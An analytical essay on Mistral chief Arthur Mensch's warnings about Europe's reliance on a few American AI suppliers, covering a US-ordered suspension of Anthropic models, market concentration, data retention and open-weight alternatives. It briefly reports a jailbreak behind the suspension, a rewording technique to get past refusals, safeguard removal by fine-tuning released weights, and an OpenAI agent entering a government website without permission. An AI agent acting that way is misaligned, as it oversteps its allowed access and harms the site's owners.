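| 10% of one year's wages, spread over five years | 0.9 trillion ÷ 5 | 0.18 trillion | 2% |
| €10,000 a year per person | €10,000 × 400 million | 4 trillion | 44% |
| Revenue from data centres | 20 billion × 400 gigawatts | 8 trillion | 89% |

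Mensch also gave 8 trillion for the third calculation, twice the correct result. His 400 million people would have to include many children and pensioners. The arithmetic in the fourth calculation is right, but it would mean European employers spend almost as much on AI as on wages. At 20 billion per gigawatt, 45 gigawatts of data centres could supply 0.9 trillion of AI a year.

The 10% figure comes from Mistral, which spends the equivalent of a tenth of its wage bill on AI. Mensch acknowledged that a company that makes the technology adopts it faster than others. Mistral's engineers no longer write code by hand, and he said the company's productivity had doubled in six months, which a steelworks can't expect. He told the inquiry that customers generally buy a technology only if it costs no more than half the value it brings. By that rule, European employers would spend 10% of wages on AI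 only if it brought gains worth at least 20% of wages, or €1.8 trillion a year. Only 20% of EU companies used AI in 2025, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu.

The forecast is therefore little more than a guess, but Mensch's warning doesn't depend on it. Even the lowest figure in the table, 180 billion a year, is about 70% of the 250 billion that he says Europe now pays the United States each year for digital services. A supplier that could cut off that much AI would have considerable power.

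### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Four months after the speech, one supplier, Anthropic, did switch off its best models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all customers. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says it did so to comply with a directive received on 12 June. The directive ordered it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

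The letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. The company had seen a demonstration in which the technique uncovered a few minor software flaws. It objected that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Access began to return the next day, according to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (2026). By then Anthropic had added a new classifier, a filter that blocks attempts to exploit software flaws, according to Kanchwala's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*.

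In an interview for *Europe's AI sovereignty is under threat. Could Mistral be the answer?* (Nolan, 2026), Mensch called the episode "a validation of what we've been warning our customers about." The episode proves his second step, that someone other than the user can turn the AI off. But his speech was about the power of companies, and here a government gave the order while the company protested. The US government could have sent the same letter to twenty American developers as easily as to one, so for a bank in Frankfurt, the developers' nationality mattered more than their number.

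Competition also limited the damage. Anthropic's other models and OpenAI's models kept working, so most customers could switch to a slightly weaker model. They would have had a harder time if the order had covered every American model. To protect against that, a customer needs at least one capable supplier, or a downloaded model, outside American control.

Companies also restrict access on their own initiative. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving businesses that are more than half owned by companies from countries it doesn't sell to, such as China, even if the businesses operate elsewhere. No government ordered the policy, so it is closer to what Mensch described in New Delhi.

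The June order also weakens an argument against Mensch's warning. The Belgian writer Jo Caudron argues in *Why Europe must step out of this AI race* that no superpower could use its dominance in AI as a weapon without bringing down the whole world order. That may be true of a total and permanent cut-off, but the United States withdrew two models for 18 days without bringing down the world order. A government can use such a mild measure as a threat because it risks little by doing so.

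### How few suppliers there are

Menlo Ventures, an American investment firm, estimated in *The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (2025) that Anthropic received 40% of companies' spending on language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%, for a combined 88%. Menlo is a large investor in Anthropic, so it has reason to publish figures that favor Anthropic, but the combined share matters more here than the order of the three.

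Competition authorities often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results. A market with one supplier scores 10,000, and one with a hundred equal suppliers scores 100. American authorities call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. These three companies alone contribute 40² + 27² + 21² = 2,770.

The same estimates also show fierce competition. In 2023 OpenAI had 50%, Anthropic 12% and Google 7%. Within two years OpenAI had lost almost half its share and Anthropic had overtaken it, which would be unlikely in a cartel. Yet the three companies' combined share rose from 69% to 88%, at the expense of other providers.

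Their revenue has grown sharply since then. Anthropic's was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). That is about $185 million a day. Mistral's target for December is $80 million a month, which Anthropic takes in about every ten hours.

Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which equals 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. No new competitor could make such commitments, so they help keep others out. They also make Anthropic dependent on its suppliers, because it has to keep paying them even if its customers leave. Vontobel's *Open vs. closed models*, an investment manager's analysis, finds that reported profit margins are concentrated among chip makers, while most model developers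 run at a loss.

Authorities have worried most about those suppliers. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The developers had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. The staff warned that such deals could make it harder to switch cloud providers and limit other developers' access to computing power. In July 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority concluded that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of British spending on cloud infrastructure, and that competition was not working well. Mensch told the French inquiry that Europe imports 80% of its digital services from the largest cloud companies.

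Which companies count as the "three or four" depends on the part of the industry. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead in models; Amazon, Microsoft and Google lead in cloud services; and Nvidia leads in chips. Only Google leads in both models and cloud services, and it also designs its own AI chips.

Mensch himself gave evidence against his third step. On the *Big Technology Podcast*, he said that about ten laboratories know how to build leading models, that their techniques spread freely and that none can keep an advantage, according to AI Productivity's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch*. He could reply that many companies know how to build a leading model but few can afford to run one for millions of customers. He told the French inquiry that a gigawatt of data centre capacity costs about $50 billion over five years. He also expects today's low prices to end, and said investors accept losses because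 companies that have captured both supply and demand can raise prices later. Nobody can test that prediction while the leading developers are still competing for customers.

### Who would hold the button

The strongest point in favour of Mensch's remedy is that an open-weight model on a company's own machines would have kept running through the June order. But *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026) argues that an open licence gives a country little independence without the people, organisations and shared development to support it.

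Local infrastructure is harder to obtain. Mistral still relies partly on American chips and cloud services, as Nolan points out, and Washington can restrict chips too. Mensch's answer to this is more careful than his speech. In June he said the chip industry was fairly balanced, because American designers need factories in Taiwan and South Korea, which need machines from ASML in the Netherlands. In May he told the inquiry to stop thinking of sovereignty as isolation and to think about leverage. Europe doesn't have to make everything itself, but if it sells the United States something it needs, Washington has a reason not to cut Europe off.

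The remedy may also work without Mistral. Huxiu reports that one Mistral customer switched to the Chinese open models Qwen, GLM and Kimi, running on European servers, and halved its costs. The customer now controls its own copies of the models, which neither Washington nor Beijing can disable, but it still depends on Chinese developers for new versions.

If a company instead rents AI from a national supplier, its own government can give the order. Many French companies would prefer that to an order from Washington. But Mensch said in New Delhi that everyone who runs AI should hold the button, and a customer of a French data centre still doesn't hold it.

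### The two-year window

At the May hearing, Mensch warned that Europe would become a "vassal state" and that in two years it would be too late to act. The deadline has more to do with electricity than with models. He said France has an average surplus of about 9 gigawatts, and that companies with enough money will take it for their data centres within two years, whether or not they have customers. After that, anyone who wants to build a data centre will have to wait for new power stations. Electricity makes up only about 10% of the cost of producing tokens, so a country that only sells the power leaves 90% of the value to others.

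This claim is more precise than the one in New Delhi, and Mistral's own plans show how hard it would be to act on. The company aims for 200 megawatts by 2027, about 2% of the French surplus. Mensch told the inquiry that it would reach 1 gigawatt in 2028 or 2029, and in June the target was 2030. Even on the earliest date, Mistral would have about a ninth of the surplus when the window closes. Building data centres for all 9 gigawatts would cost some $450 billion at the price he gave. Mensch asked for governments to buy from European suppliers, which would make lenders more confident that somebody would buy the tokens.

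The inquiry's members seem to have accepted much of Mensch's diagnosis. They adopted their report on 8 July after hearing 112 people, and Theatrum Belli's *Dépendances numériques* summarises it as describing a "vassalised" France. Mensch was one of the witnesses, so the report's similar language is not independent support for his view.

### "Negligence" and the safety debate

On 29 September Mensch told CNBC that the American debate about AI safety had been "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors" (Constantin, 2026, *'A cover for the negligence'*). The day before, OpenAI had cancelled the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it did not meet the company's safety standards. Earlier that month an OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government website without permission, an Anthropic researcher had resigned in protest, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had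 urged developers to improve their models more slowly.

Mensch had been making a similar case all year. In February he called warnings of extreme risk "distraction tactics", according to *CEO of Mistral AI says warnings about extreme risks of artificial intelligence*. In May he told the inquiry that one American competitor was very good at "the marketing of fear", and that Mistral's models could find all the vulnerabilities Mythos was said to have discovered.

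The charge of negligence has some support, since agents that break into other people's systems are a failure of control. The claim that the debate is a cover is harder to support. OpenAI gave up sales by cancelling a model, and a company that only wanted to look responsible could have found a less expensive way to do it. The incidents also make the risk look more real, which weakens the claim that the warnings are a distraction. Mensch himself said that agents with many tools "can go and do things that you do not expect". He wants companies to contain and monitor their agents, which Mistral helps its customers do, and he has no plans to slow down.

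His suspicion is connected to his fear of concentrated power. Safety rules often cost a small developer nearly as much as a large one. Mistral employs five people to deal with regulation, which a company of 1,000 can afford but a founder with three colleagues can't. If Amodei's slowdown took effect while Anthropic was ahead, it might also preserve that lead. Competitors therefore have good reason to examine the details of any safety rule, but that isn't evidence about whether the danger is real.

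In the same interview Mensch said the American lead was "not extremely large". Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (2026) reported on 9 October that he expected Mistral to catch up within months. Mistral had just released Mistral Large 4, which put France third in the world in model capability, behind the United States and China, according to *Avec son nouveau modèle, Mistral place la France au troisième rang mondial* (Saillofest, 2026). That ranking doesn't show how far behind France is. But if Mistral does catch up with so little revenue, three or four companies can't be as firmly in control as Mensch fears.

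### "Leftovers"

By autumn, Mensch was arguing with European politicians as much as with American companies. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, had said in September that Europe could gain enormously from AI without developing the most advanced models. *Mistral-Chef* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Max Junestrand, who runs the Swedish legal software company Legora, considers a competitive European laboratory unrealistic and would rather build applications on models bought from others.

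Mensch replied on 15 October with an essay, "Build or surrender", and five days later he said Europe would get "leftovers" if it stopped building leading models. Constantin (2026) sets out the main points in *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI*. Europe already pays American cloud and software companies more than €260 billion a year. The owner of a closed model decides its price, its permitted uses and which versions stay available. Giving up on leading models would lock Europe into economic dependence "unprecedented in the history of civilizations", though the history of colonial trade makes that description hard to accept.

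By Mensch's own rule, a customer gets value worth at least twice what it pays. If Europe imported €0.9 trillion of AI a year, its companies would gain at least €1.8 trillion and be at least €0.9 trillion better off after paying for it. A gain of that size would strongly support von der Leyen and Junestrand's case.

Mensch's best reply is that, over time, American suppliers would spend their revenue on research in the United States and increase their lead, leaving European customers with fewer alternatives when prices rose. Jarek Kutylowski, chief executive of the German translation company DeepL, agrees that Europe needs its own models to keep more of the value. But their argument depends on the American lead lasting, and Mensch has told CNBC that the lead is small and shrinking.

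### The case for having few developers

Some economists doubt that anyone can control AI for long. Bruegel, a think tank in Brussels, argues that the leading models quickly become alike because computing is becoming more efficient and developers can't stop others from copying their work. It cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reportedly trained a model on the output of a better one, a technique called distillation. Bruegel wants Europe to concentrate on using AI in its industries.

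Mensch told the inquiry that distillation makes models cheaper but doesn't help a developer make up lost time. He is probably right about reaching first place, since a model can't learn from another's answers until the other exists, and the leader can close the account of anyone it catches copying. But most customers don't need the best model. If a copy arrives six months later at a tenth of the price, a purchasing department can use it to match valve orders. Concentration matters most for work in which six months make a difference, such as finding flaws in software before an attacker does.

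A second argument for having few developers is cost. Voss, a software blogger, cites an estimate that the cost of training the largest models has multiplied by about two and a half each year since 2016. At that rate, the cost grows almost a hundredfold in five years. If ten companies each train a similar model, together they spend ten times as much for much the same result, and none of them may be able to afford to train the next model.

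Countries have dealt with this problem before in railways, electricity and telephones. OpenUK, which represents the British open technology industry, points to public utilities, cooperatives and common carriage, which obliges a company to serve everyone on the same terms. Such rules could stop a developer from favouring its own applications or refusing a competitor as a customer. They would not have helped anyone on 12 June, because a common carrier must still obey its government.

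A small number of developers may also be easier to oversee. At the New Delhi summit, Altman proposed an international AI body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Such a body could inspect four companies far more easily than four hundred. The June order shows that oversight can be effective in such an industry. With one letter, the Commerce Department cut off hundreds of millions of people's access to a model, and the developer strengthened its safeguards before access was restored.

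It also shows how badly oversight can go. Anthropic received no details of the concern and, by its account, had no transparent legal process. If the government was wrong, it shut down a valuable product everywhere without good reason. Large companies can also influence their regulators, and Mensch complained to the inquiry that American companies have far more lobbyists in Brussels than Mistral. A government that relies on four companies for defence and tax revenue may struggle to punish any of them.

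The hardest objection for Mensch to answer is that nobody can recall released weights. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't add a classifier to their copies, and users can remove safeguards by training the model further. If Mistral's models can find everything that Mythos was credited with finding, releasing their weights would permanently give that ability to criminals as well as security teams.

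Mensch could reply with the argument Anthropic made in June, that withdrawing a model achieves little when other models can already do the same thing. This argument holds for abilities that are already widespread, but not for the first model with a new and dangerous ability. A developer could keep such a model closed until others had caught up and defenders had repaired the flaws it found, and then release the weights. Until then, the few companies with the newest models could still cut off access to them.

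## Dependence on a closed-model supplier, and what open-weight models change

Losing access is only one risk for a business that rents a closed model. In a July 2026 LinkedIn post addressed to company leaders, Mensch wrote that closed-model providers were forcing customers to let them keep data, and that they gained "immense leverage" as companies connected models to more of their internal information. He added that some labs had "a track record of going after their most successful customers" using what they learned, according to The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Mensch says proprietary AI models give labs a front-row seat*. He advised companies to use open models, store their data in open systems and train models on their own work.

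### What the providers keep

The claim about data was largely true of Anthropic's best models when Mensch made it. Some businesses have contracts for zero data retention, under which the provider discards each prompt and answer after processing it. From 9 June 2026, even these businesses had to accept 30 days' storage to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, as Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains. They could keep using older Claude models under their existing terms.

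Anthropic said it needed the data because some attacks show up only across many requests. For example, a person might reword a forbidden question hundreds of times until one version works. By default, Anthropic's staff can't read the stored text. If software flags something, a few approved reviewers may read it, and a log records each time they do. Anthropic can keep flagged material for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*.

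Many businesses refused to use Fable 5 on these terms, and Microsoft restricted its use internally, as Willing reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (2026). Within three months Anthropic announced a different system, which stores the data in a cloud account the customer controls. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic denied that it had wanted the data for training and said it had "never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission".

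The 30-day rule was still the default for Fable 5.2 in November, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. Eligible customers can get zero retention for their own internal applications until the new system is ready, but Anthropic may withdraw this option. OpenAI never imposed such a rule. OpenAI promised approved customers in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that it would keep neither prompts nor answers, and said it trains on business data only if the customer opts in. A court once ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs, but the order excluded enterprise customers and the court later lifted it, as The Next Web pointed out.

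These promises address only part of Mensch's complaint. A provider that never trains on the valve manufacturer's orders may still hold them for a month, during which a hacker could steal them or a court could demand them. Neither company has explained how its software will check text that its staff can't see. A provider can also tell which customers are doing well without reading their prompts, because it can see how many tokens each one buys.

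Anthropic's retreat also suggests that customers have leverage. But the customers it consulted included a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every American bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system, and a valve manufacturer would have had much less influence.

### When the supplier is also a competitor

Windsurf, a start-up, sold an AI coding agent that ran by default on an Anthropic model. After reports in 2025 that OpenAI might buy Windsurf, Anthropic cut off Windsurf's access, according to *AI Neutrality* (2026), a Vanderbilt University report. Anthropic's chief science officer said "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Anthropic was also promoting Claude Code to the same customers.

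Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) describes two later cases. In August 2025 Anthropic ended OpenAI's access to Claude, saying that OpenAI had used it to test GPT-5 before launch. In January 2026 Anthropic blocked Elon Musk's xAI, which had been using Claude through the coding tool Cursor.

OpenAI then took a similar step against Cursor, after Musk's SpaceX bought the company for $60 billion. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), published on 28 August, OpenAI proposed to stop supplying models on 12 November and said it would provide no new ones before then. It argued that Musk's companies had broken contracts before. The contract let OpenAI cancel after a change of owner, and Cursor's users had 11 weeks to prepare to lose the models over a dispute they had no part in. In early December OpenAI reversed the decision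 under a new deal, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models* (2026).

In all four disputes, the customer, its owner or its likely future owner developed rival AI models. None of the customers was a bank or a manufacturer. The cases support Mensch's claim that labs compete with successful customers, but not his claim that they use customers' data to choose which ones to compete with. The Next Web noted that he offered no evidence for the second claim.

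Anthropic's head of healthcare, Syed Mohiuddin, answered the charge at an investors' event in June, saying "Claude Code didn't kill Replit and Cursor," according to Semafor. Cursor's sale price supports his claim. Brookings also cites an estimate that Claude Code, Cursor and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot have roughly equal shares of the market for AI coding tools.

Anthropic's contract still gives it wide freedom. As of March 2026, its commercial terms barred customers from using its models "to build a competing product or service", whereas Google and OpenAI barred customers only from developing competing models. Under Anthropic's terms, the valve manufacturer could probably build a purchasing application for its own use. If it sold the application to other manufacturers and Anthropic later launched a purchasing product, the manufacturer could be in breach without having changed anything.

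The law offers such a customer little help. European rules on switching cloud services protect customers who choose to leave a provider, but not those the provider cuts off, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026). American law often allows companies to refuse to deal with competitors. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) want a rule against unjust discrimination in price, speed or quality of service. Such a rule would help a small software company competing with Claude Code, though a supplier could still argue that it had good reason to distrust a particular customer.

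### Records that stay with a software vendor

A company can choose its model freely and still depend on the vendor that holds its records. Mensch's advice to store data in open systems addresses this problem, which open weights can't solve.

Suppose the valve manufacturer's vendor meters outside agents' access, as ServiceNow, SAP and Workday do, and the manufacturer's agent makes five requests to the vendor's database for each of 20,000 orders a year. At 10 cents a request, the manufacturer would pay €10,000 a year. At 90 cents, it would pay €90,000, as much as it saved by cutting 150 seats. It would owe the same fee whether the agent used Claude or a model running on the manufacturer's own servers.

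Mensch's July advice is harder to follow than his February forecast implied. In February he said systems of record would not change, which suggested companies could leave their data where it was, but in July he said his programme meant a complete replatforming of IT. The manufacturer could keep its accounting system and copy the data into an open store that agents read from, but it would have to keep the two consistent and pay to run both.

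### From twenty vendors to one model supplier

Replacing software with AI can also change how widely a company spreads its spending. The Herfindahl index, which competition authorities use to measure market concentration, can measure this too. It is the sum of the squared percentage shares. If a company divides its software budget equally among 20 vendors, each gets 5%, and the index is 20 × 5² = 500.

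Now suppose half of the budget moves to AI and each vendor's share falls by half, to 2.5%. Together the vendors contribute 20 × 2.5² = 125 to the index. The rest of the index depends on who receives the other half of the budget. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same value.

| Who receives the money | Calculation | Index | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
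|---|---|---|---|
| 20 vendors | 20 × 5² | 500 | 20 |
| 20 vendors and one model supplier | 125 + 50² | 2,625 | 3.8 |
| 20 vendors and three model suppliers | 125 + 3 × 16.67² | about 958 | 10.4 |

If Mensch's forecast came true in this way, the company could go from depending on the equivalent of 20 suppliers to fewer than four.

The index can also hide dependence when AI is cheap. Suppose the replacement applications cost a fifth as much as the subscriptions they replace. For every €100 the company used to spend, it now pays €50 to the vendors and €10 to one model supplier. The supplier's share is 16.7%, and the index is 625. The company appears almost as diversified as before, yet the applications that replaced half of its software would stop working if the supplier cut it off. The small firms that replaced Salesforce for a few hundred dollars a month would look very safe by this measure.

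Using three suppliers helps only if the company can quickly move work between them. If each supplier has an independent 5% chance of cutting it off in a given year, a company with one supplier has a 5% chance of losing all its applications. With three suppliers, each running a third of the applications, it has a 14% chance of losing at least a third of them. Moving work quickly requires testing every application on at least two models in advance.

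Buying the same model from another seller adds little protection. Anthropic's suspension in June also covered customers who used its models through AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. Their access was due to return later than access through Anthropic's own services, as McCann reported in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (2026).

### What a company gets with the weights

A model downloaded to a company's own machines would keep running through a suspension like June's. Its developer can't raise the price of a token or retire the version the company has tested. The company can also move the model to a different host, and if it rents the hosting, several hosts can compete to run the same model.

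A company can also adapt an open-weight model. The hedge fund Bridgewater and the start-up Thinking Machines Lab further trained Qwen3-235B, an open Chinese model, on the judgements of Bridgewater's investors. The Decoder reported that it then handled financial documents with 84.7% accuracy, compared with 78.2% for the best leading model, which means about 30% fewer errors, at nearly one fourteenth of the running cost. The two companies did the comparison themselves, and both had reason to want this result. But expert knowledge missing from a general model's training data could plausibly help with such a narrow task.

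The company still needs chips to run an open-weight model. Mistral Medium 3.5 has 128 billion parameters and runs on four graphics processors, according to Machine Herald's *Mistral Medium 3.5 Folds Chat, Reasoning, and Coding* (2026), an AI-written news report. At one byte per parameter, the model takes up 128 gigabytes, too much for one processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. Four such processors provide 320 gigabytes, which leaves room for the documents the model is working on. Mistral Large 3, with 675 billion parameters, would need more than twice that memory just to load.

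Renting four processors at an illustrative $3 an hour each would cost about $105,000 a year if they ran all the time. A company with a token bill of $10,000 would lose heavily by switching to them. Renting them for only 2,000 working hours would still cost $24,000, though the company could instead pay another host by the token. For a company with a bill of $1 million, hosting would be a small cost, though it would probably need more than four processors, as well as staff to look after them.

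A download also doesn't include later versions. The manufacturer's copy will match valve orders as well in 2030 as it does today, but its developer may have stopped publishing weights by then. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, finds vigorous competition among models but high concentration in computing power, data and skills. Open weights make it easier to change models, but the customer still has to compete with everyone else for the same processors and engineers.

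### Which Mistral models a company may use freely

The licence determines what a company may do with weights it has downloaded. Mistral uses several.

| Model | Released | Licence | Use by a large company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | Apache 2.0 | May use, modify and host it commercially |
| Mistral Small 4 | March 2026 | Apache 2.0 | May use, modify and host it commercially |
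| Mistral Medium 3.5 | April 2026 | Modified MIT | Exceptions apply to companies with high revenue |

Mistral released Small 4 under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that lets anyone use and sell modified versions (Mistral AI, *Introducing Mistral Small 4*, 2026). Medium 3.5 has a modified MIT licence. The ordinary MIT licence is similarly permissive, but Mistral's version excludes companies with high revenue. The large enterprises Mensch is advising fall into this group, so they may need a separate agreement with Mistral before running Medium 3.5 on their own machines.

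A reference site's entry on Mistral AI lists further models under research or non-production licences, and some that the company sells only as a service. Fortune reported that Mistral drew criticism in 2024 for releasing closed models through Microsoft's cloud. Because the terms vary by model, a customer has to check the licence for each new version, including Mistral Large 4, released in October 2026.

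Open weights also don't show customers how Mistral made the model. Mistral published Large 3's weights but no information about its training data, according to the European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3*. The manufacturer can adapt the model, but it can't check whether a competitor's documents were in the training data, or rebuild the model without them.

### How far behind Mistral is

In December 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese, and they trail the leading closed models by some months. Mistral has had to catch up with both. According to Mistral AI, Large 3 ranked sixth among open models when it came out on LMArena, a site where people compare models' answers.

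Medium 3.5 did better, scoring 39 on an index of general ability run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, far above the median of 15 for open-weight models, according to LabIndex. It also solved 77.6% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. But in June *Mistral a-t-il déjà perdu ou compris où se repositionner ?*, a column in Le Monde Informatique, described Mistral as far behind, especially since the release of Claude Mythos. In July The Decoder judged that Mistral couldn't compete on raw performance with Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

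Large 4 came out on 6 October, after those assessments. Mensch based his prediction of catching up within months partly on this model. On 8 October, he told the radio station France Inter that Mistral had trained it with much more computing power and would soon become much better at mathematics, according to Journal du Net.

Being a few months from catching up is a stronger claim than being a few months behind, because the leaders keep improving. A developer that is *L* months behind and wants to catch up in *T* months has to improve 1 + *L*/*T* times as fast as the leader. If Mistral is six months behind and wants to catch up in four months, it has to improve two and a half times as fast as Anthropic or OpenAI.

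Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, Fable 5.1 at the end of August and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, a month after Mensch's October interview. According to Stellar Moments, Mensch said in January that Mistral's open models were two to three months behind the best closed ones. If he was right, Mistral had still not closed the gap nine months later. More likely, he was too optimistic in January, which is a reason to be cautious about his October claim until independent testers have compared Large 4 with the newest closed models.

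The gap matters more for building an application than for running it. The valve manufacturer could have Claude Code write its purchasing application and then use a smaller open model to read order confirmations. If Anthropic cut off the manufacturer's access, its engineers would have to use a weaker tool to change the application, but the orders would still go out. This way, companies can get much of the protection Mensch recommends while still using the best closed models.

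### Moving to Mistral's paid platform

If the manufacturer takes Mensch's advice and gives Mistral the half of its budget that went to Anthropic, its Herfindahl index stays at 2,625. The switch protects it from an American order against a particular American model, and Mistral says its hosted services retain no data. But Mistral can still change its prices, and if another company bought Mistral, the manufacturer could face the same uncertainty as Cursor's users.

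The more of Mistral's platform the manufacturer uses, the more it depends on Mistral. If it rents only Small 4, it can download the same model and run it elsewhere. If it also uses Studio, it keeps its agents, data sets, tools and workflows in a registry that Le Monde Informatique describes as a system of record, the category Mensch exempted from his forecast. If it adds Workflows, it also relies on Mistral to coordinate the steps of each order.

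Mistral has good commercial reasons to sell these additions. In January Mensch said that models were becoming a free layer and that the value was in training, customising and deploying them. *Up the Stack* argues that competition will leave AI labs little lasting profit from models, so they will seek it by embedding services in their customers' businesses and deliberately creating switching costs. The argument applies to Mistral at least as well as to Anthropic, since anyone can download several of Mistral's models for free.

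Customers might also worry about what Mistral's engineers learn during months on site. Semafor reported that some companies see the engineers AI labs send to help them as a form of reconnaissance. Mistral sells the same kind of help, and an open licence for the model doesn't restrict what Mistral does with what its engineers learn, so the manufacturer would need a contract that covers this.

Leaving Anthropic could be easier for a company that calls Claude from its own program, keeps its own records and regularly tests a second model than leaving Mistral would be for a heavy user of Studio and Workflows. Before signing, the manufacturer could ask Mistral to run a trial version of the purchasing application for a week on another company's servers, with all of Mistral's services turned off. It would then know whether it could leave with its workflows, order history and any specially trained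 weights, or only with a general model it could have downloaded anyway.
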